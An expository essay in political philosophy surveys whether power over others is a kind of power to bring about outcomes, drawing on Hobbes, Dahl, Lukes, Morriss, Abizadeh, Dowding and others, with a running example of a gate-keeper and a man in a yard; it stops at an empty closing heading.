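# Whether power over others is a kind of power to bring about outcomes

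## What it means to ask whether power over others is a kind of power to do things

In social and political theory, the word "power" has two main uses. It can refer to the power to do something, such as lift a stone, close a factory or win an election, or to one person's power over another, such as a jailer's power over a prisoner. Theorists call an agent's ability to bring about outcomes *power-to* and the power one agent has with respect to another *power-over*. They have disagreed for more than half a century about how the two are related. Some hold that power over a person is simply another ability to bring about outcomes, where the outcome is what that person does or undergoes. Others hold that it is a distinct phenomenon, which a list of what people are able to achieve would not include.

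The answer matters for the study of power. If power over people is a kind of ability, then a researcher who wants to know who runs a town needs to find out who can bring about what there. Otherwise, the researcher could know all of that and still not know who runs the town.

### Hobbes, Weber and Dahl

Thomas Hobbes gave early formulations of both uses, eleven years apart. In *Leviathan* (1651), Part I, he defined a man's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". Some of these means are natural, such as strength, prudence or eloquence. Others are instrumental, such as riches, reputation and friends, which people use to acquire more means. Taken alone, this definition requires only an agent, a means and a goal. A castaway strong enough to build a raft has power in this sense, even if there is no one else on the island to have power over.

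Hobbes had given what sounds like a quite different account of power in the *Elements of Law* of 1640. He argued that because one man's power hinders the effects of another's, power is simply "the excess of the power of one above that of another", and that equal powers destroy each other when opposed. By this definition, a castaway has no power while he is alone, because there is no one whose power his could exceed.

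Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, treats the two statements as early expressions of rival conceptions of power, one as a relation between an agent and outcomes and the other as an asymmetrical relation between agents. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Field (2014), in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, explains the 1640 line with two people who race for an apple. The slower runner can run and grasp, but the faster one makes that capacity worthless. But Field also finds that Hobbes's early text mostly uses "power" for a person's own faculties. Hobbes defines glory and honour as an excess of power, which would be redundant if "power" already meant the excess. He also describes opponents as equal in power, though in the comparative sense they would have none. On her reading, the comparison determines what a person's power achieves but is not part of what the word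 means.

In the later book, Hobbes ties power to effects, but he thinks that most effects depend on how other people behave. Riches are power when their owner is generous, because generosity wins friends and servants, whereas a rich miser only attracts envy. Even natural faculties count as power only when they are "eminent", which Field takes to mean conspicuous enough for others to acknowledge. So if Field is right, the writer who gave the best-known statement of power as ability believed that in society every such ability depends on other people's help, or at least their forbearance.

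Hobbes's excess is still not quite what people mean by power over someone, because the faster runner gets the apple without making the slower one do anything. The sociologist Max Weber came closer by defining power as the probability that someone who has dealings with other people is "in a position to carry out his own will despite resistance", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005). *The four dimensions of power* (2020) quotes more of the sentence, in which Weber adds that the basis of this probability does not matter, so it could be strength, money or charm.

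In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl held that A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do ...". He reached this definition by comparing two cases. In the first, a man on a street corner commands all the drivers to keep to the right, and they do, but he has no power over them because they were keeping to the right anyway. In the second, a policeman has power over drivers because he can order traffic that normally goes straight ahead to turn, and it turns. Dahl then limited the concept to relations among people, although we also commonly speak of power over animals and objects.

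### Having a power and using it

A person can have power over someone without using it, just as a sleeping swimmer can still swim a mile. In 1974 Steven Lukes, whose *Power: A Radical View* shaped much of the modern debate, described power as something that A exercises when A affects B against B's interests. He changed his view in 2005, writing that power "is a potentiality, not an actuality". Dahl is inconsistent on this point. His definition uses "can get", which describes an ability, but two pages later he glosses it as "a successful attempt by A", which leaves out a person who never attempts anything. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, reports that critics came to call this the exercise fallacy, the mistake of finding power only where someone visibly uses it. But Dahl measured power by comparing how likely B is to respond if A acts with how likely B is to respond if A does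 not, and that comparison can be made even for an A who never acts.

Victorian law gave John Stuart Mill an arbitrary power over his wife, which he deplored and declined to use. Abizadeh (2025) argues in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* that Mill had the power all the same, because if he had wanted some outcome concerning her, he could have obtained it. He could not give the power up without a change in the law. The same article describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out before he speaks, so that he gets what he wants without using his power. Theorists dispute whether his good fortune in such moments is power or a kind of luck, but few would deny that he could give an order and have it obeyed.

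Abizadeh also distinguishes *effecting* an outcome, which means accomplishing something one favours, from *affecting* a person or thing, which means making some difference to it, welcome or not. Suppose a man takes out his wallet to give alms, and a thief sees it and robs him. The man helped to cause the robbery, but nobody would say that he exercised a power to have himself robbed. The distinction matters for the phrase "bring about" because power-to is a matter of effecting. An account of abilities that counted every difference a person makes would treat clumsy and unlucky people as powerful.

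The distinction between ability and exercise is separate from the distinction between power-to and power-over. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that the definitions of power-over in the line of Weber, Dahl and the early Lukes have two features: they concern relations over people, and they concern actual exercise. But neither feature requires the other, as Mill's case shows. Comparing power-to, understood as an ability, with power-over, understood as a deed, will show a difference because an ability differs from its exercise. A fair comparison considers ability on both sides, comparing what A is able to do with what A is able to do with respect to B.

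### Ada, Ben and the gate

Suppose Ben is in a walled yard with a single gate, which Ada controls. She can carry him out, lock the gate, threaten to burn his letters if he leaves, or persuade him to go or stay by giving him reasons. She can also do nothing, while still being able to do any of these things.

These acts affect Ben in different ways. Carrying him moves his body without involving his decisions. Locking the gate removes one option and leaves him to choose among the rest. The threat leaves the gate open but attaches a penalty to walking through it. Persuasion works through what Ben believes or wants, and if he leaves, he does so on his own judgment. When Ada does nothing, Ben's day may go exactly as it would if nobody controlled the gate, but he can come and go only because she allows it, whether or not he knows this.

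The three definitions above sort these cases differently. Under Hobbes's 1651 definition, Ada has power in all of them, provided she has the means to get what she wants. For Weber, the clearest case is Ada carrying Ben while he struggles. Persuasion is harder to place, because if it succeeds Ben has stopped resisting. For Dahl, the clearest case is the threat. Carrying fits his definition awkwardly, since it is not obvious that a man carried through a gate *does* anything. Persuasion fits Dahl's wording if Ben would otherwise have stayed, yet many people would hesitate to say that Ada has power over Ben merely because she can give him good reasons. All three definitions allow that Ada has power even while she sits by the gate and reads, because Hobbes's "means", Weber's "in a position to" and Dahl's "can" all still apply to her.

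### What "a kind of" can mean

Calling one thing a kind of another can commit a speaker to more or to less. A square is a kind of rectangle, and the lengths of a rectangle's sides are enough to tell whether it is a square. Someone who knows those lengths has missed nothing about the square. Murder is a kind of killing in the sense that every murder is a killing, but a list of who killed whom does not show which killings were murders, and it leaves out most of what makes murder matter.

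The claim that power-over is a kind of power-to is open to the same range of readings. The literature has no settled names for them, so the three labels that follow are this report's own:

- The **inclusion claim**: every case of power-over is also a case of power-to.
- The **demarcation claim**: one can pick out the cases of power-over from other abilities by their outcomes alone.
- The **replacement claim**: a full account of who can bring about what leaves out nothing that matters about power-over.

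Even if the inclusion claim is true, so that whenever Ada has power over Ben there is something she can bring about, the demarcation claim does not follow. Suppose the outcome is that Ben is out of the yard by noon. Ada can bring this about by carrying him, by threatening him, or by telling him truthfully that the wall is about to fall. If only the carrying and the threat show power over Ben, the outcome cannot explain the difference, because it is the same in all three cases. A defender of demarcation can reply by describing the outcomes more finely, so that "Ben leaves because he is afraid of Ada" is a different outcome from "Ben leaves because he is afraid of the wall". This reply works, but the description now includes the relation between Ada and Ben that we were supposed to identify from the outcome. Much of the dispute is about how much the description of an outcome may include.

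A description of the outcome may also leave Ben out. Suppose Ada wants a quiet lane and gets it by locking Ben, who sings, behind a gate. The outcome she brings about is a quiet lane, but Ben is the one who is worse off. Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, a reply to Abizadeh, allows for this in his definition of social power, which covers more than power-over. He defines it as the capacity to effect an outcome with the assistance of some people, thereby affecting others, whom he calls patients. If he is right to list the patients separately from the outcome, then we have to ask whom Ada's power affects as well as what outcome she can bring about.

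The replacement claim can fail even if the demarcation claim holds. Suppose that in one case Ada is a warden who answers to an inspector, and in another she found the key in the street and answers to nobody. In both cases she can keep Ben in the yard until evening, so her ability to control the gate is the same. Defenders of replacement will say that a full account must cover everyone's abilities, including Ben's, and that this captures the difference, since Ben can complain and have Ada dismissed only if she is the warden. Their opponents will say that it also matters by what right Ada holds the key, and that no list of abilities includes rights. Someone can also accept replacement while rejecting demarcation, by holding that power over others can't be clearly separated from other abilities but that a person who knew all the abilities would miss nothing important.

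The inclusion claim looks the safest, but its truth depends on how broadly we define power-to. If bringing about an outcome requires an intentional act, then power-to excludes what the godfather gets from his eager henchmen, and anyone who counts that as power over them has a case of power-over without power-to. Abizadeh avoids this problem by speaking of what an agent can *obtain*, which covers both what she accomplishes by acting and what comes to her because of who she is. Merely affecting someone raises a similar problem. If Ada leaves the gate swinging and it hits Ben, she has affected him without accomplishing anything. Someone who wanted to call her capacity for such accidents a power over Ben would have to give up inclusion or define power-to loosely enough to include the man with the wallet.

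### The positions

Writers who take power-to as basic treat power-over as one species of it. Peter Morriss, who takes power to be the capacity to effect outcomes, holds this view, as do Parietti, the feminist theorist Amy Allen and Lukes in 2005. Those who take power-over as basic argue that all the power that matters in social life is power over somebody, so that an official's power to close a road comes down to her power over drivers and road crews. Abizadeh, who rejects this view, finds versions of the underlying conception in Dahl and Michel Foucault. Pamela Pansardi has argued that power-to and power-over are two aspects of one thing, because a person's power to do something also depends on her relations with other people. Morriss answered in *A response to Pamela Pansardi* (2012) that this interdependence is a fact about the world and does not change the concept of ability. *Some reflections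 on the power to/power over debate* (2017) judged their exchange inconclusive and proposed a position in between. Others hold that power-to and power-over are separate phenomena that no single account should try to unify. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes this view to Thomas Wartenberg and to Hanna Pitkin's 1972 book, but Parietti credits the same book with the first version of the argument that power-over depends on power-to. The two readings of Pitkin may conflict less than they seem to, since a writer can grant that every power over a person is an ability and still deny that an account of abilities would tell us what we wanted to know about it.

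## The case that power over others is one kind of power to bring about outcomes

Much of the case for treating power over people as a kind of ability comes from the political philosopher Peter Morriss, author of *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987, reissued with a long new introduction in 2002). He defines power as a capacity "to effect outcomes", where outcomes are states of affairs. This definition does not mention a second person, but Morriss thinks it covers power over people because of the verb "effect".

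### Effecting an outcome and affecting a person

We can affect only what already exists, such as a person we frighten or cheer up. To *effect* something is to bring it about, and we effect states of affairs, such as a contract being signed, not people. So if power is the ability to effect things, "Ada has power over Ben" is incomplete until we name a state of affairs involving Ben that Ada can effect, such as his staying in the yard or signing a paper.

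Morriss also gives the example of an almsgiver whose wallet attracts a thief, which makes trouble for any definition of power based on affecting. Abizadeh adds the case of an aspiring leader who orders a crowd to march, and the crowd shouts back a refusal. She has caused people to do something they would not otherwise have done, which comes close to Dahl's formula for power, yet she has no power over them.

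Abizadeh then supposes that the man with the wallet is an undercover police officer who wants a known mugger to strike. His movements and the mugger's are the same as before, but now he does exercise power, because he favours the robbery. Abizadeh calls this the welcome test. After the event, we ask whether the agent favoured what happened, and before it, whether the outcome would occur if the agent favoured it. Abizadeh accepts that, by the second question, even the almsgiver had the power to get himself mugged, provided there were muggers about, though it was a power he neither wanted nor exercised.

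A person can effect an outcome without intending it. Abizadeh imagines a film producer who uses his control over careers to coerce women into sex. Women in the industry come to fear him and defer to his artistic judgment on set, and years later he goes to prison. He intended neither result, but he liked the deference, and he liked it out of the same wish to subordinate women that led him to abuse them. Abizadeh therefore counts the deference as an outcome the producer effected and the prison sentence as one he only caused. The case is useful because much of what powerful people get from others is a by-product of things they do for another purpose.

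### Ability and ableness

Morriss distinguishes *ability*, what a person can do when conditions are suitable, from *ableness*, what the person can do in the conditions that actually hold. A strong swimmer stranded in a desert has the ability to swim but not the ableness. Students of voting similarly distinguish a voter's a priori power, which depends only on the rules, from a posteriori power, which also depends on how the other voters are disposed to vote. Ableness can be scarce in a way that ability is not. Any number of people may have the ability to drive the last car in a rental lot, but once one of them takes it, the others lose the ableness to drive it.

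Most power over people is ableness, and it depends largely on other people. Menge (2018), in *The role of power in social explanation*, describes a boss who can fire an employee only because, once she gives the word, the personnel department stops his pay, the guards keep him out of the building, the computer staff close his account and his colleagues stop working with him. If they all ignored her, she could not fire him. Abizadeh makes the same point about lifting boulders, which a person living among others can do partly because nobody is disposed to interfere. Pansardi's case for a single concept of power, in *Power to and power over* (2012), rests on this kind of dependence. Morriss, however, treats the other people as part of the conditions under which the agent is able to do something.

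This makes the reductive view more plausible than it may first appear. Its defenders can agree that the boss's power, unlike muscular strength, depends on a whole organisation, and still hold that it is an ability to bring things about.

### The argument in steps

The argument itself is short:

1. If A has power over B, there is some x that A can get B to do or undergo.
2. If A can get B to do or undergo x, A can bring about the state of affairs in which B does or undergoes x.
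3. That state of affairs is an outcome, and an ability to bring about outcomes is power-to.
4. So whenever A has power over B, A has a power-to.

The word "get" needs to mean the same thing throughout the argument, which is about effecting outcomes. In a loose sense the aspiring leader got the crowd to refuse, but she did not effect that outcome. If "get" is read as "effect", the second and third steps are hard to fault, and a critic has to attack the first. It is difficult to imagine someone who has power over another person but could not get that person to do or suffer anything, so a critic would do better to look for people who are subject to power that no particular agent has.

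If the argument works, it proves the inclusion claim, that every case of power-over is also a case of power-to. It doesn't prove the converse, since a castaway who can build a raft has power-to without having power over anyone. It also doesn't prove the demarcation claim, because its steps don't distinguish Ada's ability to threaten Ben out of the yard from her ability to warn him about the wall. It doesn't prove the replacement claim either, because every case of power-over could belong to this wider class even if the features it shares with the class aren't the ones that matter.

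The argument also establishes power over B only one x at a time, whereas people who say that Ada has power over Ben usually mean that she could get a number of things from him. Theorists have long disputed how far one such power is evidence of another. Dahl warned that influence in one area of policy gives no ground for inferring influence in another, while Lukes wanted to attribute power "across issues and contexts". Menge describes the difference in terms of dispositions, some of which can show themselves in only one way and others in many. The reduction is compatible with either view, but adding up the separate powers is difficult. Morriss points out that a buyer with enough money for one car may be able to buy B's car or C's car but not both. Similarly, an employer may be able to dismiss either of two workers, giving each reason to fear her, but be unable to dismiss both because the shop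 could not survive losing them.

### Lukes's change of mind

Lukes based his 1974 definition, which refers to B's interests, on the notion he thought lay behind all talk of power, that "A in some way affects B". The almsgiver is a counterexample to that notion, because he affects the thief without exercising power over him. When Lukes began to treat power as a potentiality in 2005, he also moved from the idea of affecting someone to that of bringing about effects. He conceded that his earlier definition had covered only the exercise of power, and only one kind of it, domination, and so left out power over others that benefits them.

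In *Nobody to Shoot?*, his later exchange with the political theorist Clarissa Hayward, Lukes takes "the capacity to bring about effects" as power in the general sense. He describes his own subject as power over others, then more narrowly as power over others that dominates them, and more narrowly again as domination that works by shaping people's desires and beliefs against their interests. This suggests that he sees power over others as one kind of power in the general sense.

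Lukes did not concede that the wider concept was the one he needed. Morriss had given three reasons why we need a concept of power. In practical life we want to know who can bring about what. In an example from the political theorist Brian Barry, the CIA needs to know whom to bribe. In moral contexts we want to know whom to hold responsible. And when we evaluate a society, we ask both how far its citizens can meet their own needs and how far they are free from the power of others. This last reason treats power over people as a separate question, since a society might feed its servants well and still leave them at their masters' mercy. A defender of replacement would answer that we can find out how free the servants are by listing what their masters are able to do to them, but we would still need to know which of those abilities are relevant.

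Lukes's account of responsibility is a harder test for the reduction. He holds that agents can have power whose effects they do not intend, and that these effects can come from a failure to act. His example is a city where poor and racially oppressed people cannot find decent housing. He counts as powerful, among others, officials whose routine decisions help to keep things that way, even if they don't see a problem. His reason is that they could have made a difference by acting otherwise. This is an ability, so Lukes has not gone back to defining power as affecting, even though by Abizadeh's test the officials need not have effected the bad housing, since they may not have favoured it. They are responsible for failing to use a power to bring about better housing, and the reductive view can easily describe this.

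Hayward raises the case where there is no such official. Suppose the housing pattern is the combined result of what renters, buyers, lenders and planners do, and none of them could control it. Lukes calls this a structural constraint, not power. Hayward thinks the study of power should cover it, because the constraint is social in origin and falls much more heavily on some people than on others. If she is right, there is power over the poor that is nobody's ability, and the first step of the argument fails. A defender can reply that Hayward is concerned with constraints that people can remedy, and that if a constraint can be remedied, some group must be able to end it. But the people who could together end a housing pattern may not be the ones who benefit from it, and may not know that they could end it. Calling this group powerful does not identify who is subject to what. Here the reduction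 depends on a decision, which Lukes shares, to attribute power only to agents.

### Gilabert's definition

The philosopher Pablo Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* (2018), a paper that grew out of a dispute with Rainer Forst about physical force, gives the reductive view a more exact form. His definition has four terms:

- A, an agent;
- S, a subject, which may be a thing, another agent or A itself;
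- O, an outcome;
- C, the circumstances.

In circumstances C, A has power over S with respect to O to the extent that A can voluntarily settle whether S exists or behaves so as to produce O. In the example, A is Ada, S is Ben, and O is Ben's presence in the yard at noon. C includes the height of the wall, the key in Ada's pocket and the fact that no one on the other side would let him out.

If Ben would stay in the yard no matter what Ada did, she does not settle whether he stays, even if she wants him to. Dahl's man on the street corner has no power over the drivers for the same reason. Gilabert recognizes that requiring the outcome to depend on what the person does could be too strict. Suppose Ada orders Ben to stay, but her brother would have ordered it if she had not. Ben would have stayed either way, but it would be strange to conclude that Ada's order was not an exercise of power. Gilabert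 answers that without her order, the outcome would not have come about in exactly the same way.

That answer relies on a distinction Gilabert borrows from the economist Amartya Sen between a *culmination outcome*, which is only the final result, and a *comprehensive outcome*, which includes the process that led to it. Gilabert's example is a union or party whose members may prefer to run it democratically, even if it would then achieve less of what they want. In the yard, "Ben is outside at noon" is a culmination outcome, and "Ben is outside at noon because Ada threatened to burn his letters" is a comprehensive one. The ability to bring about the second differs from the ability to get Ben outside by giving him good reasons.

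So a defender of the reductive view can say that the process by which Ada gets her way is one of the things she can bring about. This greatly weakens the objection that accounts of ability consider only results. It is less clear that it solves the problem of demarcation. Ada might be a warden, or she might have found the key in the street. A comprehensive outcome can include this difference, since only the Ada who found the key can bring it about that someone with no right to do so keeps Ben in. But we need a theory of rights before we can describe the outcome this way.

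Gilabert himself marks off power over other people by putting another agent in the place of S, not by the outcome. This definition is clear but broad. Under it, anyone who can persuade another person with honest evidence has power over them, and so does someone who uses another's body as a shield. Gilabert accepts this breadth on purpose. He argues that if one theorist reserves "power" for domination and another for respectful cooperation, they will talk past each other, and each will have ruled out by definition some hypotheses about how social life works. His term covers both good and bad forms, and he leaves it to moral argument to tell them apart.

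In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh instead defines social power as the capacity, in a given structural context, to bring about outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others, where either group may be empty. Kolodny objects that this definition makes every power an agent has a social power, probably because the castaway's ability to build a raft also fits it if both groups can be empty at once. Both proposals treat power as a capacity to bring about outcomes, and both explain what is social about it by giving other people a place in the definition.

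### Is the reduction trivial?

A sceptic may object that anything can be described as an outcome. If Ben is humiliated, his humiliation is an outcome, and if he lives at Ada's mercy, that is an outcome too. The claim that power over others is a kind of power to bring about outcomes would then be true whatever power over others turned out to be, and we would learn nothing from it.

The claim does rule things out. It implies that the almsgiver did not exercise power over the thief, and that Hayward's housing market has no power over anyone if no agent controls it. Gilabert likewise denies that a system of property rights has power over workers, although he thinks it explains much of the power employers have over them. People dispute all of these judgments, which they could not do if the claim were empty. The worry about Ben's living at Ada's mercy is better founded, because that outcome is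 just Ada's power over Ben under another description. To avoid circularity, a defender has to start with outcomes that we can identify without knowing who has power over whom, such as Ben's staying in or handing over money.

A more serious version of the complaint is that the reduction explains nothing, and here Morriss largely agrees. He compares power to the "dormitive power" of opium. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so doesn't tell us what in opium has this effect. He also thinks that a person's powers are too varied for any general theory. The abilities to lift fifty pounds, read, speak German and make others do things have little in common beyond being abilities, so calling power over others an ability does not tell us how it works.

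Menge thinks the first of these points goes too far, because we do explain why a glass broke by saying that it was fragile. Even if fragility is not itself the cause, the glass's structure is, and calling the glass fragile points us to that structure. He finds the second point more convincing and tests it on social power alone, which he defines as an ability to affect what other agents do or are disposed to do. He looks for something that would give people this ability in a wide range of settings, and concludes that neither force, access to resources nor collective acceptance does so. He gives the example of a boss whose colleagues carry out her dismissals only because they are fond of her and cannot bear to see her sad. She can make her staff work late, but knowing why she can would not help anyone understand other workplaces.

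If Menge is right that power over others is too varied for a general theory, that does not favour the opponents of the reduction, because treating power over others as a subject of its own would not make it any more uniform. His result does weaken the hope that replacement might be useful in practice, since a full account of who can bring about what would have to be assembled case by case.

### Dowding and strategic interaction

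The political scientist Keith Dowding raises another objection to Morriss's account, about strategic interaction, in *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008). Morriss calls it the vehicle fallacy to identify a power with the thing that confers it. Alcohol gives whisky the power to intoxicate, but the alcohol is not that power. For the same reason, Morriss holds, a person's money is not the person's power. Dowding replies that there is no fallacy if we measure resources relationally. What a thousand pounds enables someone to do depends on how much everybody else has, and a measure of money that takes this into account is already a measure of power. He concludes that strategic considerations are part of the concept of power.

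Dowding reports in a footnote that decisions on American state supreme courts side with the first judges to vote more often when judges vote in order of seniority than when they vote in reverse or random order. Each judge has one vote under any of these rules, so their formal abilities are equal. But the voting order makes some judges more likely to be on the winning side. This may be because later judges vote strategically or because they defer to senior colleagues.

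Morriss can answer this, because ableness takes account of actual conditions, and the order of voting is one of them. But other people, unlike the weather, respond to what the agent does and to what they expect the agent to do. If Ben learns that Ada means to threaten his letters, he may post them to his sister, and then the threat she could have made yesterday no longer works. To know what Ada is able to do, we need to know how Ben would respond to each thing she might try, and how she would respond to that, rather than just what she could change if his behaviour were fixed.

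An account of ableness can include this without changing any of the four steps of the reductive argument. Ada's power over Ben is still her ability to bring about outcomes that involve him, but we now need a model of their interaction to find out which outcomes those are. Dowding's criticism therefore doesn't affect the inclusion claim, but it changes what the replacement claim would require. A defender of the replacement claim can no longer list each person's abilities separately and then combine the lists, because what one person can do depends on what the others would do in response.

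It also raises the question of how much of the interaction should count. Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler hold that an agent's power lies in the *game form*, the rules of a game before anyone has assigned preferences to the players. Once the players have preferences, some coalitions become more likely than others, and an agent may get what she wants because enough other people happen to want it too. Dowding calls this luck. But an account of ableness that includes how others are disposed to act seems to include their preferences as well, and then the lucky agent is more able than the unlucky one.

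## Outcome power, social power and luck

Dowding's definitions of power, set out in *Rational Choice and Political Power* (1991, reissued in 2019) and *Power* (1996), distinguish it from luck. *Outcome power* is an actor's ability "to bring about or help bring about outcomes". *Social power* is the ability "deliberately to change the incentive structure of another actor or actors" in order to bring about or help bring about outcomes. A person's incentive structure is what each of her options would gain or cost her. In *Power and Luck*, a long criticism of Dowding's approach, Lukes and Haglund (2005) point out that using social power changes the value of another person's options but not that person's preferences.

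Suppose Ada charges a toll at the gate, and a walk outside is worth five coins to Ben. If the toll is three coins, he pays and goes. If it is six, he stays in. Ada can get either his money or his company by setting the toll, which changes only what it costs him to go through the gate. Her threat to burn his letters works in the same way. If losing the letters would be as bad for him as losing twenty coins, he will stay in as long as he thinks there is more than one chance in four that she would burn them. The threat therefore depends on her reputation as well as her ability to carry it out. Dowding counts reputation among the resources that give people social power, along with money, votes and legitimacy.

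Dowding defines social power as a way of bringing about outcomes, so the inclusion claim is true of it by definition. The demarcation claim fits less well, because he distinguishes social power by its means. Ada's ability to get Ben out of the yard by noon is social power if she bribes him to leave, but not if she carries him out, because carrying him leaves his incentives unchanged. Dowding's list of means includes threats, offers, commands and the provision of information, so Ada also uses social power when she truthfully warns Ben that the wall is about to fall. His category therefore excludes some of what people ordinarily call power over others and includes some honest advice.

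### Pansardi's objection and the replies

Pansardi argues in *Power to and power over* that there is a single concept of power, and her argument also applies to Dowding's pair of definitions. To sell a house, get to work or publish a book, a person needs some people to act and others to keep out of her way, and whether they do depends largely on what they stand to gain or lose. Pansardi therefore holds that power-to and power-over describe the same social facts. She would also drop Morriss's term "ableness", since it coincides with power as she defines it.

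Morriss accepted most of the facts. He recalled a novel by Adrian Mitchell in which Friday returns home and tells his people what he learned from Robinson Crusoe about England, a cold country where people must pay someone to live indoors. His people, who have no private property in land, find this ridiculous. Morriss also mentioned an Irish property developer who claimed that the state could not seize his house because he had built it himself. Morriss wished that Pansardi had been there to correct him. But he thought that none of this affected the concept of ability. Which doors a key can open depends on which locks people have fitted, but this does not change what we mean when we say that it can open a door.

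Morriss also wanted a narrower idea of power-over. A highway robber changes the value to a traveller of handing over his purse. Someone who pays a car dealer's price doesn't change the value to the dealer of selling the car, although Morriss allowed that a skilled haggler may be somewhat like the robber. If he is right, a buyer can have the power to get a car without having power over the dealer.

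A further difficulty for Pansardi is that depending on people is not the same as having power over them. Ada can read her book by the gate only because Ben does not snatch it. Her ability to read depends on him, but if this gives either of them power over the other, it gives Ben power over Ada. Pansardi could answer that Ben leaves the book alone because the law would punish him for taking it, so Ada has power over him through the courts. Property often works this way, but this answer does not cover the case where Ben leaves the book alone out of kindness.

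In her rejoinder, Pansardi argued that an account of power as a relation best captures how social and political theorists use the word. She added that she had set out only to compare two families of definitions of power-over, not to defend any particular definition. She may well be right about how theorists use the word, but Morriss could accept this and still ask whether the relation they talk about is an ability.

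Francesco Battegazzorre, in *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate*, looks for a position between the two. He grants that Morriss's concept is broader and includes every case of power-over. But he describes social power as a relation and stresses that it works only if the other person complies. When A gives an order, B decides whether to obey, even if refusing would have serious consequences for him. Battegazzorre also requires B to have a realistic idea of what A will do, based on how A has treated B or other people in the past. He quotes the sociologist Dennis Wrong, who remarks that a man with paranoid delusions may refuse to leave his house for fear of his neighbours, but we would not say that they have power over him.

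None of the three gives a reason to reject the inclusion claim. Battegazzorre accepts it outright, and Pansardi's claim that both terms describe the same facts is, if anything, stronger. They disagree with Morriss about whether an account of A's ability has to mention the people through whom she gets her way, a question that bears more on the replacement claim.

### Barry and Dowding on luck

In "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?", Brian Barry defines *luck* as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and *decisiveness* as the amount by which that probability rises if you do try. The two add up to your chance of success when you try.

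Suppose Ada wants Ben to stay in the yard. On a wet day there is a 70 per cent chance that he will stay anyway, so her luck is 0.7. If locking the gate makes it certain that he stays, her decisiveness is 0.3. On a fine day he is eager to go out, so her luck falls to 0.1 and her decisiveness rises to 0.9. For Barry, power depends on the range of opposition a person could overcome, so Ada's power is the same on both days because she has the same lock. Now suppose Cora also wants Ben to stay but has no key. On a wet day she gets what she wants 70 per cent of the time, entirely by luck. Lukes and Haglund give the example of Mexico and Costa Rica. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier but no more powerful.

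Dowding defined an actor's power as the probability that he gets what he wants if he acts, taken over all possible worlds that differ from ours only in what everybody else prefers. Pansardi argued that if other people's preferences matter to whether someone has outcome power, then having outcome power means being able to override those preferences, which is the same as having social power. But overriding people's preferences does not always require social power in Dowding's sense. A shareholder with 51 per cent of the votes wins whatever the other shareholders want, and she does not have to change what any option is worth to them. Her power is social in that it exists only because company law does, but Dowding's term does not cover it.

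Dowding thinks much of what Barry calls luck is not a matter of chance. Some groups get what they want, without acting, "because of the way society is structured", and he calls this *systematic luck*. He admits the phrase sounds odd and says he means something closer to fortune or destiny. Capitalists are his main example. They benefit because governments that must soon face an election cannot accept the short-term costs of moving to socialism, so capitalists need not do much to prevent it.

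Dowding draws the distinction partly to block what he calls the blame fallacy, the inference that if some people are powerless, others must be stopping them. He discusses Gary, Indiana, a town dominated by US Steel, which polluted the air there for years before the town passed rules against it. The explanation he favours is a problem of collective action. In a model that goes back to the economist Mancur Olson, it pays a resident to join a campaign only if

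B × P − C + D > 0,

where B is what clean air is worth to her, P is the chance that her own effort decides the matter, C is what the effort costs her, and D is any satisfaction she gets from taking part. In a large town P is close to zero. Unless she enjoys campaigning, she stays at home, and so do her neighbours, even though all of them would be better off if they all campaigned. The company gets its way without having to do anything.

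Nearby East Chicago acted earlier than Gary. Dowding attributes this partly to the accident that an unusually able person worked in the public attorney's office, which is luck in the ordinary, unpredictable sense.

He does not deny that companies also have power, which they may hold in reserve. To tell power from luck, he asks what happens when someone challenges a company's interests. A company that is merely lucky will not be able to respond.

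### Does luck explain anything?

Lukes and Haglund object that calling something luck means declining to explain it. A person may be lucky to inherit a factory, but it is no accident that a society has factory owners or that they can do as much as they can. Countries with a social democratic history, such as those of Scandinavia, distribute income and welfare differently from other capitalist countries. They take this as evidence that political choices determine how much power capitalists have, and argue that describing what capitalists enjoy as luck takes those choices out of politics.

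They argue similarly that the cost of collective action, C in Olson's model, depends on social conditions. In the United States, workers who try to form a union risk losing their jobs because the law protects them weakly and imposes only mild penalties on companies that break it. In the American South, racist attitudes kept striking white workers from joining with black workers against the mining companies. When a company deliberately raises the cost of organising, Dowding can readily agree that it is using social power, since it is changing workers' incentives. Cases where nobody meant to raise the cost are harder for him.

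Lukes and Haglund blame four restrictions in Dowding's idea of social power, each of which they would relax:

- Power must be deliberate. But an investor can put people out of work without knowing that they exist.
- Power must take the form of positive action. But the United States showed its power by not ratifying the Kyoto protocol on climate change.
- Power must serve the wants of whoever has it. But what a judge personally wants is supposed to be irrelevant when he passes sentence.
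- Power must work through incentives. But it can also change what people want. In John Gaventa's study of an Appalachian valley, the miners who had once fought the mine owners eventually acquiesced.

These are good objections to treating all power over others as social power, but they are much weaker against the idea that power is an ability to bring about outcomes. The investor, the judge and the government could all act otherwise, as Lukes's housing officials could. Only the miners' case is difficult to describe in these terms, and only if no one was ever in a position to bring about their change of heart. Lukes and Haglund's formula goes further than Dowding's in a different respect, because it says that the powerful are capable of and responsible for *affecting* other people's interests. Without the word "responsible", it would include accidents of the kind that Morriss excluded when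 he distinguished affecting from effecting.

Dowding answered Lukes in 2021, in an exchange partly about prejudice. When people assume that a male mechanic knows more than a female engineer just because he is a man, Dowding called this the mechanic's luck, which he may then use as a source of power. Lukes held that people who perpetuate such a prejudice exercise power even if they do not mean to. Dowding agreed that prejudice plays a part in power when someone uses it to gain an advantage, and that unthinking bias can deserve blame. But he denied that prejudice is always power over its victims. He thought that saying so would take away an important part of their agency, their ability to fight back.

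In the same exchange, Lukes wrote that power can be most effective when it is least observable, and that Dowding's view, in its strongest form, recognises only the intentional and observable use of resources. He also suggested that he and Dowding disagreed less about how the world works than about how to describe it. This seems largely right for Gary, since both could give the same account of the steel company and the residents. But whether we call the company powerful or lucky affects whether we hold it responsible.

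### Power without action

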